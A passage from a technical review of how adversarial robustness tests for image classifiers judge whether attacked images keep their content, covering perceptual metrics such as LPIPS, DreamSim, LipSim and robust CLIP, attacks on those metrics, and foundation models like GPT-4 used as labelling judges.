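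The search was also biased, because it used DINOv2 to find differences that CLIP misses and so could not find pairs that both networks embed alike. It also didn't measure how often CLIP misses differences between ordinary pictures. The pairs are different photographs, whereas a robustness test compares an image with a perturbed copy of itself. A tester who uses CLIP as a judge has reason to worry about missed changes, but can't estimate from this search how many there would be.

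### Training on more than one kind of similarity

One response is to train networks on human judgments that depend more on meaning. AligNet, a project of Google DeepMind and several German institutions, uses odd-one-out questions, in which a person picks which of three images doesn't belong. A teacher model, fitted to human judgments about objects, guides the training of other networks. AligNet's developers say in the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* that ordinary vision models struggle with objects that are related in meaning but look different.

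*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) tested the resulting networks at three levels of abstraction. Agreement with people improved most for coarse distinctions and less for fine ones. Any gain on fine distinctions was surprising, because the teacher's data covered only coarse structure. At one level, the networks matched the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other (89.21%).

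These gains are real, but robustness tests seldom depend on distinguishing coarse categories. Learning that a horse is more like a deer than a truck doesn't establish whether an attack has turned a particular horse into a deer. That depends on the border between two neighbouring classes, and it involves kinds of images that people have rarely seen.

Breadth of training also seems to matter. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) compared specialised measures with general-purpose models on a range of similarity tasks. The specialised measures generally did worse outside the task they had trained on. The paper's UniSim models, trained on several tasks together, came first or second on nearly all of them. DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks it wasn't trained for, such as deciding whether an attacked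 image has kept its class.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses the red circle problem. Its metric accepts a written prompt that names the aspect to compare, such as lighting, pose or background, and people answered odd-one-out questions about that aspect alone. A tester could in principle compare only the make of the car and ignore the paint. This suits robustness tests better than any single score, because what counts as content depends on the task. The metric would still need to be tested on attacked images, since its training set consists of synthetic pictures.

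### Replacing the pixel limit with an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, put a learned distance in place of the pixel limit. They define two threat models, a threat model being a statement of which perturbations an attacker may use. The unrestricted one covers every image that a classifier and a person label differently. The perceptual one covers only perturbations that people cannot notice, and it is the one they study. Since no formula for human perception exists, they approximate it with LPIPS. An attack on an image x with label y succeeds if it finds an x' with

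f(x') ≠ y and ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier and φ(x) collects the rescaled activations from all layers. This version leaves out the learned weights and takes a square root.

The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, which is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. If the result lies outside, the attacker multiplies the penalty by ten and starts again. Training works as in ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may choose any perturbation within the LPIPS limit. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the outcome against four older attacks, under an ℓ∞ limit, an ℓ2 limit, slight warping and recolouring, and against their own:

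| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | All four older attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| The worst of several attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS limit | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The fourth column counts images that the model labels correctly under every one of the older attacks. LPIPS training scores highest there without having used any of them, but it considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On a hundred classes of ImageNet, with a fifth attack based on JPEG compression, its best result was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best other method.

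The likely reason is that LPIPS gives similar values to attacks that are about equally visible, so a single limit can cover all of them. In ℓ2 distance, by contrast, recolouring a whole picture is a very large change, and warping it slightly can be too.

To check LPIPS against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an ImageNet photograph and its attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers. When the images were identical, people said "different" only 4.1% of the time. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack.

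That is strong evidence about whether people can see a change. A change that nobody can notice doesn't change the label, so a sufficiently tight LPIPS limit would preserve the label. But the viewers didn't name what they saw, and they judged photographs from ImageNet rather than the tiny ones in CIFAR-10. It is unknown how many of the LPIPS attack's successes had lost their original content. The 9.8% in the table therefore depends on the unchecked assumption that changes within the limit preserve content, as does robust accuracy under a pixel limit. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit also excludes harmless but visible changes, such as a sticker on an object.

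Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *SPAT*, call an attacked image semantically correct if it is perceptually similar to the original, and they use low LPIPS scores as evidence of this. Their attack, like that of Stutz and colleagues, perturbs an image's compressed code instead of its pixels. They report that the resulting images often resemble the original but are invalid, because a person would also assign them to the class the model predicted. To prevent this, they train the compressing network to keep the codes of different classes apart. The need for this remedy is a good argument against defining semantic correctness by perceptual similarity.

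### The choice of network

An LPIPS distance depends on the network that supplies the activations. Addepalli and colleagues examined this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, where they wanted models to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual limit. A change that large can make an image of a frog begin to look like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still trains the model to label the image "frog", and in their experiments, doubling the limit reduced one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

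Images within the perturbation limit fall into an oracle-invariant set, whose members keep the human label, and an oracle-sensitive set, whose members lose it. LPIPS computed with a standard AlexNet gave similar distances to both sets, but LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network separated them well.

AlexNet was also the network that tracked visibility best for Laidlaw and colleagues. The two results are compatible because two perturbations can be equally visible even if only one changes the label. The activations of an adversarially trained network should move further when an attack changes the edges and textures that people use.

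The evidence for the separation is weaker than it sounds, because no raters sorted the images. Addepalli and colleagues counted every attack made against an adversarially trained model as oracle-sensitive and every attack made against an ordinary model as oracle-invariant. That is reasonable as a tendency, but at 8/255 Bartoldson's raters found that most attacks that fooled even a very robust model left the label intact. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because an attack designed to change an adversarially trained network's answer has to move its activations, so a large distance in such a network is partly a result of the attack's design. Having people label attacks against several kinds of network would show how much of the separation is due to content.

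The training method uses the finding in the following way:

1. Up to a limit of 12/255, train as usual, on the assumption that no label changes.
2. Beyond that, make every other attack oracle-invariant by maximising L(x + δ, y) − λ·LPIPS(x, x + δ), where L is the classifier's loss. Train the model to answer as it does on the original.
3. In the remaining turns, attack without the LPIPS term, and train the model towards a blend of its answers on the original and on a strongly attacked version.

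The LPIPS term in step 2 penalizes changes that would move an adversarially trained network's activations a long way. That network is a running average of the model being trained, so it needs no extra training. The blend in step 3 allows the model's prediction to change a little under attack. If the model gives "deer" a probability of 5% on the clean frog image and 60% on the strongly attacked one, and the clean prediction has a weight of 0.8, the target for "deer" is 16%.

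The resulting small network labels 80.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 50.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 80.5% and 49.9% for the best comparable method. At 16/255, under two attacks that use no gradients and so tend to leave the correct label unchanged, its accuracy is 29.6%, compared with 27.2%. Removing the LPIPS term lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 78.5%, while accuracy under one of those two attacks stays about the same. The term thus mainly prevents the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that training on mislabelled images causes.

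Addepalli and colleagues trained a second network to tell whether a perturbation was made for the image it is paired with or for another image. It can do this because perturbations that change content follow the outlines of the picture. Steering attacks with this network instead of LPIPS worked nearly as well, giving 80.6% accuracy on unaltered images, so the benefit isn't specific to LPIPS.

Step 1 is open to doubt because Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255. Such errors are acceptable in a training method if the model improves on balance, but they matter more in a test. A test based on the model's own activations could miss the same changes of content that the model misses. Using a separate adversarially trained network carries a similar risk, because a distance built from its activations would probably miss the same changes of digit that such networks miss as classifiers.

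### One threshold for every image

To decide from a distance whether an image's content changed, a tester has to choose a threshold. The tester can't derive one from agreement on forced choices, because each choice compares two variants of the same reference. A metric could agree with people on every triplet and still need a different threshold for each image. For example, suppose all distances from one photograph were multiplied by ten and the others stayed the same. The ranking of that photograph's variants and the score on NIGHTS wouldn't change, but no common threshold would work any more.

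People can't easily fill the gap by giving scores, because they find it hard to score pairs of images consistently. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* uses relative comparisons for this reason. Same-or-different tests do compare pairs from different references, but the answers show whether people can see a difference, not whether the content changed. *LipSim* (2023), which presents a metric with a mathematical guarantee against small attacks on the metric itself, notes that NIGHTS has such a test but that its makers had not yet released the data.

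The correlation of 0.94 is also inconclusive. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it from 21 averages, one for each of seven attacks at each of three strengths. It shows that LPIPS generalizes well across kinds of attack, but averaging hides any variation between photographs. Laidlaw and colleagues say the threshold of visibility may depend on the image, and Swain and colleagues expect it to vary between images and domains.

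Pixel limits have to vary with contrast. Addepalli and colleagues halved their limit for invisible changes from 8/255 to 4/255 for photographs of house numbers, many of which are low in contrast. LPIPS might correct for some of the differences in contrast, since it discards the overall strength of the activations at each position, but nobody in these studies measured whether it does. Addepalli and colleagues chose the smallest weight λ for their LPIPS term that kept the label in most images, so the label changed in an unknown minority.

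The right threshold probably depends on the pair of classes too, as it does for digits under a pixel limit, but none of these studies reports thresholds class by class.

Perceptual metrics are more reliable for comparing perturbations of the same image, because they were fitted to make such comparisons. If several perturbations of a photograph all fool a model, a metric can identify the one that looks closest to the original. Showing that version to the raters gives the attack its best chance of being valid, and the raters still decide what the image shows.

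## Can a similarity measure withstand an attack on itself?

LPIPS, DreamSim and CLIP similarity are all computed with neural networks, which are vulnerable to adversarial images. A tester who uses one of them to decide whether an attack changed an image's content is therefore relying on a measure with the same weakness as the model under test.

A similarity measure can make two kinds of error. It can assign a large distance to an image whose content hasn't changed. The tester then discards the image as invalid, and a real model error goes unrecorded. It can also assign a small distance to an image that now shows something else. The tester then keeps the image and marks the model wrong for correctly changing its answer.

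An attack on a classifier can produce changes in content that the similarity measure misses, even if nobody is trying to fool the measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' attack looks for an image that misleads a classifier while staying within an LPIPS limit. Every image that LPIPS wrongly places near the original is within that limit. Some of these images may show a different class, and a good classifier is most likely to change its answer on those, so the attack tends to find them.

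### Attacks aimed at the measure

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, produced false alarms on purpose. For photographs from a hundred classes of ImageNet, they searched for the perturbation that solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05 of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²,

where φ(x) holds the network activations that LPIPS compares. Nearly all the attacked photographs ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals. Ghazanfari and colleagues take 0.5, from Laidlaw's results, as the point at which people notice a difference.

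They call the perturbations nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful. A change of 0.05 is about 13/255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The large LPIPS distance may therefore partly reflect a visible difference between the images. It is still a false positive for a change in content, because the photographs show the same objects as before.

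DreamSim has the same problem. *LipSim* gives examples in which the DreamSim distance between a picture and its attacked copy is as large as the distance between the original and a picture of something else.

### Attacks that reach the measure by accident

An image made to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. A measure can therefore give a wrong distance for an image made to fool a different network.

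Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, looked for this effect in CLIP scores. They used an image generator to make pictures from written instructions, and steered the generator so that a classifier would mislabel the pictures. These pictures have no original to compare with, so a common check is the CLIP score, which is the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the instruction.

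If the CLIP score depended only on content, it shouldn't matter which classifier guided the attack. Hu and colleagues generated images for two tasks, with 16 rounds per task covering four choices of guiding classifier and four attack strengths. One of the classifiers, ViT-B/16, was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The CLIP score also came from a vision transformer, though a differently trained one. Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the CLIP score on whether ViT-B/16 had guided the attack, and rejected independence at p < 0.02. LPIPS showed no clear dependence on the same variable.

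This is moderate evidence of transfer. The p-value indicates that the CLIP score probably varied with the guiding classifier, but it doesn't measure the size of that variation. Attacks guided by ViT-B/16 might also have changed the pictured content more than the others, in which case the CLIP score should have differed. The LPIPS result is weak evidence against that explanation, but the study had no human raters to settle the question.

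In a smaller but more direct experiment in the same paper, Hu and colleagues used one CLIP model to guide attacks on pictures of four kinds of vehicle, such as taxis and ambulances, and then tested five other CLIP models on the results. Depending on the model, the attacks succeeded on 28% to 63% of the pictures it had labelled correctly before the attack. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 40 pictures per model, so these rates are rough. Still, a tester who attacks a classifier built on one CLIP model shouldn't use another CLIP model as an independent judge.

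Hu and colleagues address this problem by having the generator also produce an unattacked version of each picture. An attack counts only if the classifier labels the unattacked version correctly and the attacked one wrongly. LPIPS or a similar formula then compares the two. Hu and colleagues reason that comparing local detail involves less of the high-level processing that an attack could exploit. The unattacked version stands in for the missing original, but the method again assumes that a picture close to it shows the same thing.

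### Training the measure against attacks

R-LPIPS is Ghazanfari and colleagues' attempt to repair LPIPS with adversarial training. The training data are the BAPPS choices between two distorted versions, x₀ and x₁, of an image patch x. Let h be the share of viewers who preferred one of them, d_w the LPIPS distance with weights w, and g_θ a small network that predicts h from the two distances. Training solves

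min over θ, w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g_θ(d_w(x, x₀ + δ), d_w(x, x₁)), h).

The attacker perturbs one version to make the prediction wrong, and the trainer adjusts the weights to correct it. The human answer h stays fixed, as the label does in adversarial training of classifiers. The method therefore assumes that no permitted perturbation would have changed the viewers' preference.

R-LPIPS withstands attack only slightly better than LPIPS. Without an attack, LPIPS matches human judgments 69.8% of the time and R-LPIPS 69.2%, averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS. When an attacker changes one version by up to 8/255, agreement falls to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS.

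Even these attacked scores are probably too high. In several cases, an attacker who could change both x₀ and x₁ lowered the score less than one who could change only one of them, although the same perturbation was available to both. The attacks therefore evidently missed better perturbations. Croce and colleagues later attacked R-LPIPS on the same dataset with half the pixel limit, and agreement fell to 7.0%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the later one perturbed the reference patch x, which affects both distances.

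Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in Laidlaw's attack. One of Laidlaw's defended CIFAR-10 classifiers labels 9.8% of images correctly when the attack must stay within an LPIPS distance of 0.5. With an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5, it labels 0.2% correctly. The researchers present this as a stronger attack that breaks the defence.

But R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same perturbations, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues concluded that the perturbations are invisible by looking at example pictures, without asking raters, so part of the drop could come from images whose content changed. Replacing the measure changed which images the test allowed, and the resulting score doesn't show which measure better separates images whose content changed from those whose content didn't.

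### A guarantee that small perturbations have small effects

LipSim replaces adversarial training with a mathematical bound. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input, so that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

for every image x and perturbation δ. LipSim's designers build each layer of the network to have this property, which gives it to the whole network. They also scale every embedding to length 1. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂), without the square root that Croce and colleagues use.

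Suppose an attacker perturbs x₁. The resulting change in distance is

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| = |(f(x₁) − f(x₁ + δ))·f(x₂)| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖₂ · ‖f(x₂)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The second uses the Lipschitz property and the fact that f(x₂) has length 1. If two images are 0.30 apart, any perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 leaves the distance between 0.20 and 0.40.

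The bound is even tighter when an image is compared with its own perturbed copy, as in a test of whether its content changed. If f outputs vectors of length 1, d(x, x + δ) equals ½‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖², which is at most ½‖δ‖². A perturbation of size 0.1 therefore cannot produce a distance above 0.005, so a tester with any higher threshold would get no false alarms from perturbations that small.

The guarantee is useful only for small perturbations. The distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound gives no information once the perturbation's ℓ2 size reaches 2. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to about 6.

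*LipSim* also certifies forced choices between two variants, x₀ and x₁, of a reference image. Let M be the difference between the two distances. No perturbation of the reference smaller than

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

can reverse the choice. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.50 and the variants' embeddings are 0.8 apart, R is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. An older, more general bound would guarantee only 0.1.

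R can never exceed 1, however, because M is the dot product of f(x₀) − f(x₁) with a vector of length 1. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by about 0.7/255. The certificate is a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only perturbations far smaller than those in the usual tests.

A stable measure can also fail to track content. An embedding that sends every image to the same unit vector is 1-Lipschitz, and no attack can change any distance, because all distances are zero. It would also assign the same content to a horse and a screen of static. A measure of content needs distances that become large when the content changes, and an upper bound on distances can't ensure that.

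The bound can make LipSim understate a real change in content. If an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5, the RobustBench limit for CIFAR-10, changes an image of a horse so much that people no longer call it a horse, LipSim must still give the two images a distance of at most 0.125.

LipSim is first trained to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then tuned on the human choices in NIGHTS. Any link between its distances and image content therefore has to come from DreamSim and those choices.

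### Metrics built from robust CLIP models

Croce and colleagues take an existing CLIP model and continue its training on attacked ImageNet photographs, using either of two methods. TeCoA trains the image network to match each attacked photograph to the caption for its original class. FARE needs no labels. It minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ_orig is the original network, φ is the new one, and ε is 4/255. This keeps the embedding of an attacked photograph close to the one that the original network gave the clean photograph.

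To attack the resulting metrics, they perturbed the reference image in each forced choice so that the metric would pick the wrong variant. Agreement with people, in per cent, was:

| Metric | NIGHTS, unattacked | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | NIGHTS, ℓ2 of 3 | BAPPS, unattacked | BAPPS, ℓ∞ of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
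| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA), tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

The LipSim row shows its most robust version. Random guessing would score 50%, so DreamSim's 0.5% means an attacker can reverse nearly all of its correct choices. On NIGHTS, the robust CLIP models are far more stable than the earlier defences and also agree with people more often without an attack. Croce and colleagues found that running the attack longer hardly lowered these scores, and that an attack without access to the network's gradients did no better.

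On BAPPS, every metric falls well below 50% under attack. Part of the drop comes from the dataset, whose distortions are often so subtle that a perturbation of 4/255 may be large enough to change which version people would choose.

Croce and colleagues also attacked the metrics as nearest-neighbour filters for pornography. This test is closer to semantic content than choosing between two variants, which is about appearance, because a perturbation of 8/255 doesn't make a pornographic picture safe. An attacker who knew the network but not the filter's labelled examples tried to make pornographic pictures pass as safe. The share of these pictures that the filter detected fell from 91.6% to 4.2% for CLIP, from 95.6% to 5.4% for DreamSim, and from 65.8% to 26.2% for LipSim. For the FARE version of CLIP, it fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

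That model did less well when the attacker tried to make safe pictures look pornographic. The share of these pictures it recognised as safe fell from 88.6% to 50.6%.

Combining two detectors helps with only one kind of error. Croce and colleagues paired the FARE model with the pornography filter for LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images, and rejected a picture if either flagged it. Under attack, the pair caught at least 91.0% of pornographic pictures, compared with 28.2% for the LAION filter alone. But it may let through as few as 9.3% of safe pictures, because an attacker needs to fool only one detector to get a safe picture rejected.

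None of these attacks changed what the pictures show, so they measure how often a metric responds to a harmless perturbation, but not whether it would detect one that changes the content. FARE could make missed changes more common, because it trains the network to ignore every perturbation within the limit. This is probably a minor problem at 4/255 on full-size photographs, but on handwritten digits, training against large perturbations made networks worse at detecting changed digits.

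One experiment looks for different images that a metric wrongly scores as the same. Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and adjusted it until its embedding was as similar as possible to that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was uninterpretable noise, although its embedding nearly matched the photograph's. With robust CLIP, the search recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small text. Results from different starting points differed mainly in small shifts and mirror flips. These results are encouraging for tasks that involve naming objects, but a mirror flip changes the content if the task is to read a sign.

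### Measuring distance along a path

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, need a distance that withstands attack for a different reason. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different in a picture for a classifier to give another answer. The standard recipe looks for an image x that minimises

r(x*, x) + λ·ℓ(f(x), y′),

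where x* is the original, r a distance, y′ the desired label, and ℓ a loss that falls as the classifier f moves towards y′. The same formula also describes an adversarial attack. If r makes faint noise cheap, the search returns noise that fools the classifier. If r makes noise expensive and meaningful edits cheap, it returns a picture of something else.

According to Zaher and colleagues, restricting the search to images from a generator doesn't solve this. A powerful generator can produce natural-looking images that exploit a fragile distance measure, so both the classifier and the distance are wrong.

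Their distance comes from an adversarially trained network. The cost of a small step depends on how far it moves the activations in several of that network's layers. The method joins the original to another image by a chain of generated images, and minimises the chain's energy,

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k/δt) ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²,

where x_i is the i-th image in the chain, h_k holds the activations of layer k, w_k adjusts for the layer's size, and δt is one divided by the number of steps. With a single layer of weight 1, moving the activations by 6 in three steps of 2 has an energy of 18. Steps of 4, 1 and 1 cover the same distance with an energy of 27. The lowest-energy chain is a smooth path with no sudden jumps, which mathematicians call a geodesic.

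1. Encode the original and a real example of the target class, and fix them as the two ends of the chain.
2. Adjust the images in between to minimise the energy.
3. Release the far end and add the classification loss, with a weight that grows over time.
4. At intervals, find the image on the chain that is nearest to the original and already has the target label. Make it the new end and continue from there.

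Starting the search from a real example of the target class keeps it away from adversarial images close to the original. Zaher and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three image datasets and exposed failures that standard metrics do not reveal.

The images at the far end may be the most useful to a tester. They are supposed to show changed content while staying near the original, and attacks on forced choices leave such cases out. People would still have to confirm that the content changed, because the adversarially trained network may itself be wrong about some images.

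### Noise that CLIP matches to a phrase

The strongest reason to doubt CLIP similarity as a test of meaning comes from Salvatore and colleagues. They found that the images a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigns to a class vary in nearly every possible direction. They repeated the analysis for CLIP by collecting images whose similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" was at least 0.6. This threshold is high, since natural photographs reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption that fits them, and white noise scores about 0.25.

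As with the classifiers, each search started from random noise, and it stopped once the similarity crossed the threshold.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of pixel values and λ_j is the variance of the collected images along the j-th of D perpendicular directions. If images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

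A second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points, compared with about one point in a million in 20 dimensions. The measure underestimates the dimension when it is high.

For CLIP images of 150,528 values, the participation ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for natural images. The neighbour measure gave at least 3,450 for the CLIP images and about 45 for the natural ones. The nonsense phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave the same result as the meaningful phrases, and all the CLIP images looked like noise.

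The participation ratio partly reflects where the search began. Random noise varies equally in all 150,528 directions, and if the search crosses the threshold after a short distance, the resulting images keep most of that variation, whatever the phrase. The result therefore shows that the search can reach a matching image from the many random starting points tested, not that most possible images match "a photo of a bedroom".

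Noise images get the highest similarity scores, which makes CLIP unreliable for judging content. A tester can't make the check safer by requiring a higher score. An attacker who starts from noise only needs to raise the score from 0.25 to 0.3 to match a real photograph. CLIP can still sort ordinary photographs well because nobody has searched for ones that fool it, but a robustness test produces its images by searching.

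Salvatore and colleagues compared pictures with phrases, while a measure used to judge perturbations would usually compare two pictures. Ordinary CLIP also fails at comparing two pictures, as Croce's experiment with the noisy grey image shows. The noise images are also much further from any photograph than a robustness test allows, but Croce's attack reduced CLIP's agreement with people to zero even within 4/255 of the reference image.

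Robust training seems to help. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for an undefended network to about 250 for the most robust ones. That is still far above the ratio of about 10 for natural images. The distance from a random image to the nearest image the search found also grew with robustness. Starting from natural photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in much the same order.

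The search produced recognisable pictures only for a few classes in the most robust networks. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140 for those classes. It produced only noise for a network with 43.21% robust accuracy.

This is a correlation, and the sampling method may account for part of it. Larger changes to the image are needed to alter a robust network's output, so the search moves further and removes more of the initial noise. But recognisable pictures can't come from that noise, so they are better evidence than the ratio is that robust networks rely on some of the same features as people.

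Salvatore and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained CLIP model. Croce's reconstructions suggest that such a model would do better than the ordinary one, but those reconstructions start from the embeddings of real photographs rather than phrases. Running the same search on a robust CLIP model, with the gibberish phrase as a control, would show whether it still gives high scores to noise.

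## Can a large pretrained model replace the human judge?

CLIP similarity gives high scores to noise. A tester can use a large pretrained model more directly by showing it the altered image and asking which class it belongs to. If the answer matches the original label, the tester treats the content as unchanged and expects the tested model to give that label too. This costs a fraction of a cent per image, compared with about 24 cents for a ten-person panel. The method works only if the large model labels altered images as people do, and agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee that.

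### Perturbing an image for as long as the judges agree

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, built a whole robustness test on such judges. They wanted larger and more varied perturbations than a pixel limit allows, without destroying the object in the picture. Their test therefore has no pixel limit. Three models decide how far a perturbation may go: CLIP, a similar model called CoCa, and an adversarially trained classifier from RobustBench. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

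1. Compress the image into a code with VQGAN, a network that can also turn such codes back into images.
2. Change the code by a small step that raises the tested model's loss, and decode the result.
3. Ask the three judges for a label. If at least two give the original one, keep the new image and take another step from there.
4. If they don't, return to the last image they accepted and stop. Otherwise stop after 50 steps.
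5. Run the tested model on the final image.

The score, called FMR after the paper's title, is

FMR = (accuracy on the perturbed images / accuracy on the unaltered images) × 100%.

Dividing by the ordinary accuracy is meant to stop a model from scoring well just because it is more accurate to begin with. Some of the results on ImageNet were:

| Model | Unaltered | Perturbed | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
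| ResNet-50, a standard classifier | 76.26% | 30.59% | 40.11% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 76.24% | 30.55% | 40.07% |
| ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise | 76.26% | 30.61% | 40.14% |
| ResNet-50 with discrete adversarial training | 76.57% | 52.57% | 68.66% |
| ConvNeXt, a newer design | 82.05% | 45.44% | 55.38% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 81.67% | 54.93% | 67.26% |

The second and third models were built to withstand changes of style and noise. On ImageNet-C, a fixed collection of corrupted photographs, they score 45.19% and 50.41%, well above the ordinary ResNet-50's 39.20%. On Zhang and colleagues' test, they do no better than the ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods suit the fixed benchmark rather than the real world. The results may also differ because their test targets each model's own weaknesses, which a fixed collection can't do. The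 fourth model was trained on perturbations made in a space of codes instead of pixels. This training resembles the test, which may partly explain the model's high score.

Replacing VQGAN with each of four other image generators hardly changed the ranking. The paper does not report the same test with different judges, which would have been more informative.

### How the judges shape the score

Zhang and colleagues interpret a score below 100% as the gap between the tested model and the foundation models. But the foundation models act as the judges, and they would score 100% almost by definition, because the test keeps only images that most of them label correctly. The search also targets only the tested model. If it targeted CLIP, with ResNet-50 as the judge, CLIP would probably score below 100% too.

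The score also can't show that a model is better than its judges. If a perturbed image still shows a monkey, and the tested model recognises it but the judges don't, the test rejects the image and the model gets no credit.

One of their experiments shows how much a judge's weaknesses affect the measured FMR. They tested a small network on nine broad ImageNet classes, taking steps a hundred times larger than usual so that the judge would reject some images at once. It rejected 52% of the primates but only 4% of the birds. The network's FMR was 62% on primates and between 18% and 45% on the other classes. With the usual small steps, every image had at least one accepted version, and the network's FMR on primates fell to 27%.

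Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training data, which they think left it able to recognise only the easier primates. If a judge rejects hard images, the test becomes easier and the tested model looks more robust than it is. The small steps reduce the problem, but the judges still determine where the perturbation of each image stops. The search also pushes images towards the point where the judges stop agreeing, which is probably where their verdicts are least reliable.

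The paper describes its method as "scoped by the power of the oracle", meaning the three judges. It says that they may do badly in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where it suggests using specialist models instead, and that any bias in the judges carries over into the score. It also notes that an attacker with access to CLIP's weights can change CLIP's answer.

Zhang and colleagues are less worried about attacks made against other models. They cite a test that started the procedure from images a simple attack had already altered, and report that this barely affected the score, but FMR rose from 57.80% to 65.79%. By their own reasoning, FMR should rise if the attack misled CLIP, because CLIP would then discard the heavily perturbed images and keep the easy ones.

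Nobody asked people to label the final images, so we don't know how many of ResNet-50's failures were real.

### GPT-4 on attacked photographs

AutoAttack, the leaderboard's own attack, fooled Bartoldson's best CIFAR-10 model on 2,629 images. Three people labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly on average. Bartoldson and colleagues also gave these images to GPT-4, a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text as input). It labelled 1,160 of them correctly, or 44.12%.

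GPT-4 did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but clearly worse than people. GPT-4 never labelled the clean versions, so it is unknown how many of its errors the attack caused. In a trial on some of the images, warning GPT-4 that they might have been attacked improved its results by about 5%, but the team kept the simpler wording because the people had not received such a detailed warning.

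The gap between GPT-4 and people would have a large effect on the score. Suppose a tester had used GPT-4 alone and thrown out every failure whose original label it didn't give. That would remove 1,469 images, about twice the 727 that the four judges together found invalid. The model's robust accuracy would rise from 73.71% to 86.40%, compared with 79.49% under the four-judge rule. (Both corrected figures assume that the images the model got right were all valid.)

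GPT-4's correct answers are more useful than its wrong ones, because people could still recognise many of the images it got wrong. GPT-4 saw neither the clean image nor the original label, so when it named the original class, the image probably still showed something of that class. Some of its 1,160 correct answers must be lucky guesses, about 160 if it picked at random whenever it couldn't recognise an image.

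### Can people and GPT-4o tell that an image has been altered?

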